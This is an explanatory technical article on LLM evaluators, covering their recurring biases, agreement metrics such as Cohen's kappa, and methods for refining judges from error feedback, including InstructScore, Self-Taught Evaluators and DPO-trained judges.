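# Refining LLM evaluators from feedback on their errors and from human corrections

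## What is an LLM evaluator, and what does it mean to refine one from feedback?

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores, ranks or labels a model's outputs. Developers began using LLM evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive, while older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words a text shares with a reference and miss much of what makes an answer good. An LLM can apply written criteria to free text at a scale human graders can't match, but it also makes mistakes, many of which recur. Refining an evaluator from feedback means collecting its wrong judgments, finding out from a person or a stronger model what was wrong with them, and changing the evaluator accordingly, often over several rounds.

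*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic definition of an LLM evaluator as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the item to evaluate, C is its context, and ⊕ joins the two into one input, from which the language model P generates the evaluation E. The context is normally a prompt that states the task, often includes a rubric (written criteria and score descriptions), and sometimes includes few-shot examples, which are solved cases that show the model how to judge.

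An LLM evaluator may be given one answer, a pair or a longer list. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluators' outputs into scores, rankings and selections. For example, an evaluator might rate a summary from 1 to 5, pick the better of two replies, or answer yes or no when asked whether an article supports a given sentence. Many evaluators also write an explanation, which matters for refinement. If an evaluator gives a 2 where a person gave a 4, the score shows only that something went wrong, but the explanation may show that the evaluator objected to a mistake that isn't in the text.

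The most familiar use of LLM evaluators is in benchmarks. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 separate criteria, and a judge decides for each criterion whether the assistant's reply meets it. Evaluators also monitor deployed systems. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that scores a stream of e-commerce chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation.

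Evaluators also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever earns a high score. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that read the record of an AI agent operating a computer and decide whether it completed its task. Developers use these verdicts to compare agents, select training data and provide rewards. A wrong verdict misreports an agent's quality, and when it is used as a reward, the model also learns something wrong from it.

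### Errors that recur

An evaluator with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, with each pair shown in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. A verdict that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders, so this error can be detected without human labels. The summaries were very similar and nearly equal in length, so the judges had little besides position on which to base a choice.

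Other tests give lower figures. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the net preference of 21 judges for one position and found values from 0.002 to 0.192, where 0.5 would mean always choosing the same position. MiniMax-M2.7 scored only 0.020. Yet *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, the same model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Besides using different benchmarks, the two papers measured different things. In a net figure, flips towards the first position cancel flips towards the second, so a judge can score low even when many of its verdicts change with the order.

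The evidence on length bias, a preference for longer answers, is more mixed. In the *Guardian* experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but 57% when Zarei and colleagues held all summaries to a fixed length budget. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the unpadded one. The study found a larger bias towards formatting, with four of the five judges clearly favouring text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content.

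Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own outputs or those of related models. It is easy to mismeasure, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). To avoid this problem, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check and counted only those that an output had failed. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the output was their own. On HealthBench, the bias moved model scores by up to 10 points. A related bias favours machine-written text in general. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while an uncalibrated judge rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490 on an Elo scale like the one used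 in chess.

Lenient judges accept work that people would reject. Sun and colleagues tested judges of computer-using agents and found that they marked failed runs as successes far more often than they marked successful runs as failures, typically when the agent had declared the task complete. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of a user's medical question and tested whether the model's reply was suitably cautious. Four LLM judges rated between 66% and 84% of 50 replies as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. How lenient the judges appear therefore depends partly on which clinician they are compared with.

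Evaluators also misapply the standards of specialist fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies. In one of them, judges confused chronic diagnoses with newly inferred ones, which inflated the scores of the models under test. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge grading answers about Korean statutes passed generic replies that omitted a required body such as the Ministry of National Defense. It also rejected correct answers that gave more detail than the official reference. Although judges are often too lenient, this one was too strict overall.

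These errors are worth correcting one by one because rerunning the judge does not remove them. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun and that both had a strong position bias, so averaging several runs of such a judge would only reproduce the bias.

### Measuring agreement with people

Most studies measure an evaluator against human judgments of the same cases. Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of cases on which the two match. It is easy to read and can mislead badly when one label dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

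κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose people accept 90 of 100 answers and reject 10. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them on 90 cases, so pₒ = 0.90. Chance agreement is the probability that both accept plus the probability that both reject, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. The judge has 90% accuracy but catches none of the bad answers. A second judge rejects 5 of the 10 bad answers and 5 of the 90 good ones. It also agrees with people on 90 cases, but its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

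The gap between raw agreement and kappa is also large in real data. One study in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, with "85% agreement" corresponding to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain all of that gap, because their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. If both numbers came from the same cases, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, well above the one third expected from three equally common labels.

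For numerical scores the usual error measure is mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

where ŷᵢ is the evaluator's score for case i, yᵢ is the human score and n is the number of cases. An MAE of 0.5 on a five-point scale means that the evaluator is half a point off on average. MAE has the same weakness as accuracy. If 90 of 100 conversations deserve a 1 and the other 10 a 3, an evaluator that always answers 1 has an MAE of only 0.2.

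Correlation measures whether the evaluator's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's τ uses only the order of the scores. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of answer pairs that the evaluator and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Neither measure detects a constant offset, so an evaluator that scores every answer exactly one point too high has a perfect correlation despite an MAE of 1. Such an offset does no harm when the aim is to rank models, but it matters a great deal when answers need a fixed score to pass.

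All these numbers depend on whose judgments are used as the reference. The same healthcare review cites an LLM judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases and the majority of experts in 51%.

### The refinement loop

The methods differ in detail but share a cycle of four steps:

1. **Collect judgments.** The evaluator grades a batch of outputs, and the developers keep each output together with its score and explanation.
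2. **Find the errors.** They compare the scores with human ones, or look for signs of trouble that need no human label, such as verdicts that flip when the order changes.
3. **Obtain feedback.** A person or a stronger model supplies what the evaluator should have said. This may be a correction, meaning a person's replacement for the score or label, or a written account of the mistake.
4. **Update the evaluator.** The developers use the feedback to change it, and the cycle starts again.

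One pass through the cycle is a refinement round. Kleinkop and colleagues automated this cycle. At time t, their judge applies its current prompt, pₜ, to a conversation and returns a score. When a human reference score is available, the system adds it to a running history along with the judge's error. One component monitors the history and determines when to attempt an update, others select the method and the past cases to learn from, and the last proposes a new prompt, pₜ₊₁. On the default schedule for a stream of 500 chatbot turns, the system attempts an update after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, and it may keep the old prompt if it finds nothing better. The experiment was easier than real use because every turn had a human score, whereas feedback from real users is sparse, late and often contradictory.

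The cycle has no natural end. An evaluator can come to agree less with the intended human standard even if its model and prompt stay the same, because the cases it judges have changed. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. They also warn that an update can cause a regression, which is a new error on a case the evaluator used to judge correctly. Counting repaired errors is therefore not enough to tell whether a round has helped.

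The methods differ in two ways, the first of which is where the feedback comes from. Human judgments are the standard the evaluator is supposed to meet, but Li and colleagues note in *From Generation to Judgment* that they are limited in scale and coverage. A stronger model can comment on thousands of errors at low cost, but it may share the evaluator's blind spots, particularly if both belong to the same model family. Some of the *PromptOps* runs combined the two sources, with people supplying the scores and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, rewriting the rubric based on the errors.

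The other choice is whether to update the model's weights or its prompt. Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, changes the weights. It requires a model that the developers can train, and Gu and colleagues caution that fine-tuned evaluators often overfit, doing well on material like their training data and worse elsewhere. Changing the prompt works with any model that developers can query, but small changes of wording can make an evaluator noticeably stricter or more lenient.

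### A claim about generalisation

Gu and colleagues call this family of methods "feedback-driven iterative refinement". Their two main examples differ in the source of the feedback and how it is used. InstructScore collects failure modes, gets feedback on each from GPT-4, and uses the results to fine-tune a LLaMA model. JADE has people correct the evaluator's judgments and adds the most frequently corrected cases to the prompt as few-shot examples.

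The survey presents refinement as a remedy for evaluators' dependence on their training data. Even a fine-tuned evaluator may judge badly when its input differs from that data. Feedback on its actual errors should let it adapt, so the survey says the strategy "addresses the problem of models' imperfect generalization". That is a stronger claim than saying that refinement repairs known errors, and the survey does not test it. Gu and colleagues did test four other ways to improve evaluators: asking for explanations, asking the model to check itself, combining several runs, and letting several models vote.

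The evidence for the claim has to come from the individual methods, and much depends on how researchers measured success. An evaluator that has only memorized its corrections will do well on the corrected cases but no better than before on new ones. To detect this, researchers need to test it on held-out cases that humans have judged but that played no part in the refinement. Even this test is easy if the held-out cases come from the same source as the corrected ones, because the weakness that Gu and colleagues describe appears when the material changes.

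## How can a stronger model's feedback on failure modes be used to retrain an evaluator?

InstructScore is an evaluator for generated text, chiefly machine translation, that lists the errors it finds and computes its score from them. In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained it in two stages. First, LLaMA-7B, a small open model, learned from synthetic examples that GPT-4 had written. Only the second stage used GPT-4's feedback on failure modes, and most of the evaluator's accuracy came from the first.

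InstructScore reads a translation together with a human reference translation. For each error, it reports the type, location and severity, along with an explanation. A minor error subtracts 1 point and a major error subtracts 5. These are the usual weights in MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which human annotators mark each error in a translation. InstructScore reports at most five errors per sentence, so its scores range from −25 to 0. A translation with one major and two minor errors gets −7.

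### Learning from planted errors

Few datasets contain real translation errors with written explanations, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 produce artificial examples. Starting from 12 subject areas such as news and medicine, GPT-4 proposed 100 areas, then 100 topics in each, and wrote five sentences on every topic. The researchers kept one sentence per topic, 10,000 in total. For each sentence, they randomly chose the number of errors, from one to five, and the type and severity of each. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase of the sentence as the reference, wrote a faulty version containing these errors, and gave the location and an explanation of each error. For image captions and some other tasks, the starting sentences came from existing datasets. In one caption example, the correct text has a kite resting on a beach, and the faulty version has it flying towards the beach.

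LLaMA-7B learned to produce the error report when given the faulty text and the reference. The training loss was

L = −log P(t, l, s, e | x, y; θ)

where x is the faulty text, y is the reference, θ stands for the model's weights, and t, l, s and e are the type, location, severity and explanation of the errors. Lowering the loss makes GPT-4's report more probable. Xu and colleagues trained four separate models on 10,000 examples each, one for each evaluation scenario. For example, one scenario supplied only a reference, while another also required world knowledge.

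With this design, GPT-4's labels should be more reliable than when it judges unfamiliar text, because it has been told which errors to make and doesn't have to find them. That may be why the small model agreed with human ratings more closely than GPT-4 did, even before any refinement. On Chinese-English translations from the 2022 competition of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, the small model's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.404 with human ratings, compared with 0.382 for GPT-4 when prompted to score the translations directly.

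Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In one German example, GPT-4 turned "COVID-19 cases" into "COVID-19 apples", which a working translation system is unlikely to do. A model trained on such errors may misjudge the subtler errors in real translations.

### Ten ways for an error report to fail

Xu and colleagues sorted the first-stage model's mistakes on real translations into ten failure modes. The six local modes (M1 to M6) each invalidate one field of an entry, while the four global modes (G1 to G4) invalidate all four fields.

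| Code | Failure mode | Example from InstructScore's reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | The error type doesn't match the explanation | "Commuting" in place of "work" is a poor word choice, but the report labels it a problem of grammatical register |
| M2 | The location doesn't match the explanation | The location is "inspection wells", but the explanation is about the word "convex" |
| M3 | The location is not in the translation | The report quotes "aged spirit", which the translation doesn't contain |
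| M4 | The explanation refers to text that is not in the translation | The report objects to "whole family loves reading", which occurs only in the reference |
| M5 | The severity is wrong | The report calls the use of "So" for "Therefore" a major error |
| M6 | There is an error at the location, but the explanation is wrong | The report treats "annual" as an addition, although the reference contains it |
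| G1 | The reported error is not an error | The report claims an omission, but the translation includes the information |
| G2 | The report lists one error more than once | Two entries criticise the wording of the same question |
| G3 | The faulty phrase and its correction don't correspond | The report sets "with air" against "with water", which describe different things |
| G4 | One entry covers several errors | A single location includes the names of two different events |

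Checking thousands of reports by hand was too expensive, so Xu and colleagues broke the task into simple questions for GPT-4. In one example, the reference mentions a "revolutionary base area" and the translation an "old revolutionary district". The report objects to the second phrase and proposes "new revolutionary base area". GPT-4 receives the reference, the translation and the report, and answers seven questions:

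1. Which phrase does the error location contain?
2. Which faulty phrase and which correction does the explanation give?
3. Do the faulty phrase and the correction correspond to each other in the two texts?
4. Is the difference between them no error, a minor error or a major error?
5. Does the explanation fit the error type?
6. Does the explanation concern the given location?
7. Do any two entries describe the same location?

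The answers reveal most of the failure modes directly. For instance, a "no" to question 5 indicates M1, and a "yes" to question 7 indicates G2. To detect M3 and M4, the researchers looked up the extracted phrases in the translation. M6 concerns whether the explanation is true, and none of the seven questions is directly about that.

### The alignment score

Xu and colleagues turned the answers into an alignment score:

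alignment score = number of correct fields / total number of fields

A report with four errors has 4 × 4 = 16 fields. Suppose one entry has a global failure, which removes four fields, and another has one local failure, which removes one. That leaves 16 − 4 − 1 = 11 correct fields, so the alignment score is 11/16, or about 0.69.

The alignment score doesn't penalize a report for missing errors, because none of its fields cover them. If a translation has five errors and the report correctly describes only one, the score is still 4/4. The one exception is a report that lists no errors. GPT-4 then answers only whether the translation contains any error, and the report scores 1 if GPT-4 finds none and 0 if it finds any.

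### From feedback to retraining

For the refinement stage, Xu and colleagues took 2,000 Chinese sentences from the 2020 WMT competition, each with a translation from a randomly chosen system. The small model wrote eight reports on every translation, sampled with enough randomness to differ, and GPT-4 checked all 16,000. The researchers kept 4,777 reports with the highest alignment scores and fine-tuned the model on them. That is an average of more than two per translation, probably because of ties. Only 35,932 of the 56,000 possible pairs of reports on the same translation had different scores.

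The loss has the same form as before:

L = −log P(o* | x, y; θ)

Here o* is a selected report, x is the translation and y is its reference. GPT-4's feedback is used only to choose among reports that the model has already written, and training makes the chosen ones more likely. Using the model's own reports keeps the training data close to what the model can produce, but it also limits what the model can learn. If all eight reports on a translation miss the same error, training on them can't teach the model to find it.

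The appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper describes only one pass of sampling, checking and fine-tuning, although InstructScore has a reputation as an iterative method and they note that the cycle can be repeated. Their results therefore don't show whether a second round would have helped.

### Better reports, unchanged scores

Three graduate students, after two hours of training, graded the reports on 100 Chinese-English translations from the 2022 WMT competition. The "human score" below is the share of fields they found correct in each report. Precision is the share of reported fields that are correct, and recall is the share of fields in a complete report that InstructScore got right. The two correlations are between InstructScore's scores and human ratings of translation quality.

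| Measure | Before refinement | After refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human score of the reports | 0.773 | 0.879 |
| Precision, all fields | 0.778 | 0.894 |
| Recall, all fields | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| Precision, explanations only | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| Recall, explanations only | 0.819 | 0.850 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.404 | 0.403 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.515 | 0.519 |

The reports clearly improved, but their scores barely changed. Each kind of global failure became less than half as common. Local failures also became less common, except for M6, which became slightly more frequent. Xu and colleagues attribute this increase to global failures turning into local ones, though the lack of a direct question about M6 may also have contributed.

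The score depends only on the number of errors and their severity, which helps explain the divergence. Improving an error's explanation or correcting its type or location doesn't change the score. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the reports before and after refinement list the same three locations, two as major errors and one as minor. The earlier report wrongly lists "annual" as an addition, while the later one correctly notes that "meeting" should be "conference". The score is −11 both times. Neither report mentions that the translation omits "through breath" from a phrase about diagnosing disease.

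Some repairs should affect the score, since removing a false major error raises it by 5 points and changing a severity label moves it by 4. Xu and colleagues don't explain why such repairs failed to improve the correlations. The repairs may have been too rare, as an appendix table lists each kind of global failure at below 2.5%, though the denominator is unclear. If the model began reporting fewer errors in general, its scores would have shifted together, which doesn't affect correlation. The alignment score also gives no reward for finding a missed major error, even though missing one can distort a translation's score by 5 points.

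Better explanations are useful in themselves to an editor who uses the reports to fix translations. But this experiment gives no reason to expect the refinement stage to help a developer who wants to rank translation systems or supply rewards.

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes attempts to train a small model to imitate a judge of school test questions, using data in which 93.3% of the questions passed. A student trained only on the judge's verdicts passed almost everything and caught 8.3% of the bad questions. Showing it more bad questions raised this to 22.1%, and training it on the judge's full reasoning raised it to 63.1%. But the last student also rejected so many good questions that only 15.2% of its rejections were right. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.25, so the reasoning had made the student stricter but no better at telling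 good questions from bad.

Asking a model to explain its judgments as it makes them doesn't reliably improve them either. In *TQLite*, a Netflix study, Jawade and Wolfe (2026) asked four models to explain the translation errors they marked. GPT-4o became slightly better at comparing individual translations, GPT-4o-mini became worse, and there was no consistent gain overall. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, human annotators found no difference between explanations of correct and wrong verdicts on one measure of quality. Readers therefore can't safely infer from a good explanation that the verdict is right.

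Training on a stronger model's reasoning can also make a model's own reasoning worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a medical model trained this way gave more accurate answers, but its reasoning contained more faulty steps than before. The stronger model's reasoning had fewer faulty steps than the medical model's original reasoning, so the medical model had not simply copied the faults.

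### How far can the human test be trusted?

The raters used the same list of ten failure modes that GPT-4 had used to select the training reports. Their grades confirm that people could see the improvement GPT-4 had selected for, which GPT-4 might have misjudged. But a fault not on the list could have become more common without affecting the human score. Precision adds little independent support, since it is also the share of reported fields that the raters accepted. Recall is more informative because it accounts for missed errors, and it rose by only 3.2 points.

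The raters also differed considerably. Their kappa was 0.388, and their individual scores for the reports changed as follows:

| Rater | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.849 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.698 | 0.887 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 0.902 | 0.098 |

All three raters saw an improvement, but the second accounts for more than half of the total gain. Without that rater, the average gain would be about 0.065 instead of 0.106. Since there were also only 100 translations, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

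Xu and colleagues conclude that the refined evaluator can identify 85.6% of the errors in a translation, but this recall figure needs particular caution because it depends on how many errors the graduate students noticed. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested two other automatic evaluators against two sets of human annotations. The evaluators found 81% to 85% of the errors marked in the WMT competition, where annotation was less thorough, but only 33% to 44% of those marked by professional translators who annotated in great detail.

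### Errors that pass from teacher to student

GPT-4 both wrote the examples used to train InstructScore and checked its reports. A recurring mistake that GPT-4 doesn't recognise could therefore enter through the examples and be missed in the check.

Xu and colleagues' own example of their synthetic data contains such a mistake. They asked GPT-4 for a grammar error, but it changed "overwhelming the reader" to making the reader bored and explained that this altered the meaning of the sentence, while keeping the grammar label. This is the mismatch between type and explanation listed as M1 in the table above. The example shows that the training data contained this kind of error, though it can't show where the student model learned to make it. People can filter out such cases. For *XQ-MEval* (2026), a more recent dataset with planted translation errors, native speakers checked whether each error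 had been planted successfully.

The clearest measurement of how models inherit a teacher's mistakes comes from particle physics classifiers rather than language models. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same model did when trained without a teacher. Distillation still reduced mistakes overall, removing many more than it added. If evaluators behave similarly, inherited mistakes are a reason to check the result independently of the teacher, but not to avoid a stronger teacher.

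A different language model may not be independent enough to catch a teacher's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so more often when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate. A more capable teacher than GPT-4 should therefore make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder for another strong model to catch. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that when a student has learned from a teacher's outputs, their later agreement may reflect that training, in which case it is poor evidence that either is right.

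*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised decision model, and that setting them to a higher reasoning effort didn't prevent this. The shared errors may come from shared training data, unstated grading conventions or disagreements among the human raters, but the study couldn't separate these causes. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be problems with the human labels.

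Stronger teachers seem to give more useful feedback. In *BiasScope* (2026), a teacher model alters test cases to expose a judge's biases, and more capable teachers found more of them. If the teachers had only been attributing their own biases to the judge, the weaker ones should have reported more. The result doesn't rule out biases shared by the teacher and judge, since nothing would lead the teacher to look for those.

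Developers have tried two ways to limit how many of a teacher model's errors an evaluator inherits. Jawade and Wolfe replaced the single teacher with a jury of several models, whose majority votes supplied the training data for a small translation evaluator. The small models improved greatly in Netflix's own tests, but a majority vote can't remove errors that most of the jurors share. LinkedIn instead corrected the teacher before copying it. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company compared its judge of search results with a few hundred expert labels and revised its grading policy wherever the two disagreed. LinkedIn reports that agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.67 to 0.77 over four rounds. In the first round, which raised kappa to 0.71, the company corrected the human labels rather than the judge, so part of the gain came from better labels.

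### Translation metrics that explain their scores today

InstructScore's basic design, in which the score follows from a list of errors, is still in use. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that derives error locations, a quality score and an error-free label from one report. Unlike InstructScore, the system prompts GPT-4.1 mini without fine-tuning it.

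Until recently, such systems were poor at locating errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported large gaps between automatic evaluators and people in finding errors and judging their severity. LLM evaluators were the best at ranking whole translation systems, but on individual passages they did worse than much simpler metrics, including one that counts shared sequences of characters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that minor errors and rare error types remained especially difficult for LLMs. Human annotators also disagreed considerably about fine-grained errors, so the task itself may account for part of the gap.

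The best prompted systems have since caught up with experts on at least one language pair. For *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists annotate 600 English-Russian translations and tested ORBIT, a family of evaluators from Yandex, where most of the researchers work. Its strongest version combines the reports of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That version's F1 against the experts' error locations was 52.1%, compared with 45.5% for one expert measured against the others. On English-Chinese translations, where the available annotations mark far fewer errors, its F1 was 16.1%, slightly below that of a second human annotator.

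Even these systems show the gap between reports and scores seen in InstructScore. With the same solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 located errors with an F1 of 45.7% using ORBIT's instructions and 34.7% using an older prompt. But it picked the better of two translations slightly more often with the older prompt (65.3% against 64.0%). With ORBIT's instructions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro located errors almost equally well, but Gemini picked the better translation 74.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 67.0%.

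Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) note in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that the field has no established technique for scoring an evaluator's error reports. Researchers have to decide, for example, how much credit an evaluator deserves for marking a whole clause when the annotator marked one word. Popov and colleagues give full credit for finding the right place and check their results with stricter rules.

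Since prompted models can now write reports of this quality, the main remaining reason to retrain a small evaluator is cost. Popov and colleagues estimate that the three-model version of ORBIT costs about $1,720 per 10,000 passages, which is far less than the $48,920 for one pass by a professional but still a lot for a developer who needs millions of judgments. Cheaper evaluators also don't have to rely on a stronger model's error reports. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a translation metric trained to reason about quality without any error annotations.

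## Have later methods trained evaluators on their own errors with better results?

Later methods have improved evaluators' verdicts as well as their explanations. InstructScore's second stage selected error reports by how many of their fields GPT-4 found correct, and InstructScore's scores barely changed. Most later methods select judgments by whether the verdict is right, so they train the verdict directly. Evaluators trained this way often gain ten points or more on benchmarks, mostly in the first round. Gains in agreement with people's preferences have been smaller and less reliable.

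Developers check an evaluator's verdicts on cases where the correct verdict is known. They mostly use pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, since it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a correct score. Some methods discard the wrong verdicts, some contrast them with right ones, and some penalise them.

### Keeping only the correct judgments

The simplest method is rejection sampling: let the judge try several times and train it on an attempt that succeeded. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, applied it at Meta without any human preference labels. Each round works as follows:

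1. A model answers a human-written instruction in the normal way.
2. The model then alters the instruction slightly and answers the altered version. If the original asks for a three-day itinerary in Rome, the altered one might ask for a list of Roman emperors. The second answer may be well written, but it doesn't fit the original instruction, so it counts as the worse of the two.
3. The judge compares the two answers 15 times, writing out its reasoning and a verdict each time.
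4. The researchers discard the judgments with the wrong verdict and keep one of the others at random. If all 15 are wrong, they drop the pair.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the judgments they kept, and the new judge goes back to step 3.

The training loss has the same form as InstructScore's:

L = −log P(j | x, a, b; θ)

where x is the instruction, a and b are the answers in random order, and j is the judgment that the researchers kept.

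Wang and colleagues trained a judge from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 20,582 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. After five rounds, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The largest gain, 8.5 points, came in the first round, when a different model, Mixtral, supplied the judgments, and only the later, smaller gains came from the judge's own output.

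The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on deliberately difficult chat questions and from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety. On reasoning, it rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although every training instruction came from a category of reasoning tasks.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human ratings of answers. The evaluator trained on human labels scored higher after one round, at 85.6% compared with 83.9% for the one trained on synthetic pairs. But by the third round the evaluator trained on synthetic pairs was slightly ahead, at 87.5% compared with 87.0%, and a fourth round with human labels did not improve the score.

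As with InstructScore, the judge can't learn to correct an error it makes in every attempt. Wang and colleagues expect more pairs to become usable as the judge improves, but a difficult pair becomes usable only if the judge gets it right by chance at least once.

The method also still needs some human input. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that many self-trained evaluators still depend on human-written prompts, human-defined formats or a starting model trained with human supervision. Self-Taught Evaluators needs at least the human-written instructions and a model that already judges reasonably well.

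*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) extends the approach to judges of answers about images. For open-ended questions, the researchers insert errors into good answers, much as GPT-4 did for InstructScore. For questions with a fixed set of answers, they treat the majority answer from several attempts as correct, so the label is wrong when most attempts make the same mistake.

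### Contrasting right and wrong judgments

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of the wrong judgments too. It trains the judge on a good judgment, y₊, and a bad one, y₋, of the same case x:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the judge in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly differences between the two models affect the loss. At first the models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the good judgment and halves that of the bad one, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

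The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the good judgment becomes less likely, as long as the bad one's likelihood drops faster. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), which introduced a judge called Con-J, counteracts this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the good judgment.

In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), working at the company Collinear AI, used DPO to train a judge on its own judgments. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two public collections of judged cases with labels from GPT-4. This judge then assessed each training case several times, writing an explanation before each score. The researchers paired a judgment whose score matched the label with one whose score was at least two points away, and trained the judge on these pairs. They did this twice,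 first with 5,000 cases and then with 500.

On RewardBench, accuracy was 68% after the initial fine-tuning, 75% after the first DPO round and 76% after the second. Training in a single round on 8,000 cases instead reached only 73%. The first of the two rounds had already beaten that with 5,000 cases, so the advantage of two rounds can't be due to repeating the process.

In a separate comparison of ways to choose the pairs, using the labels gave the highest accuracy, 75%. Accuracy was 72% when the researchers treated the judge's most frequent score as correct, and 68% when the judge rated its own judgments, which is no better than before DPO. Trivedi and colleagues found that the judge tended to favour judgments with high scores, whether or not they were right.

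Part of the eight-point gain from the two DPO rounds also made up for an earlier loss. With fine-tuning alone, a judge trained to give scores without explanations reached 72%, about four points more than the judge trained to write explanations. After DPO, the judge that wrote explanations was four points ahead of the scores-only judge. Its explanations improved modestly. Three annotators preferred them to the explanations it wrote before DPO in 55% of cases, and to those of another comparison model in 69%. The company's headline figure of 62% is the average of the two.

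Sampling can't produce a pair when the judge is always right or always wrong about a case. Con-J instead instructs the judge to favour a given answer, so it can produce judgments for either side. For *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a separate critic model at Alibaba, which receives a verdict and writes reasoning that leads to it. If the judge is wrong, the critic writes a good judgment that reaches the right verdict, and if the judge is right, it writes a bad one that reaches the wrong verdict. Every case therefore yields a pair, including those the judge would never get right by itself.

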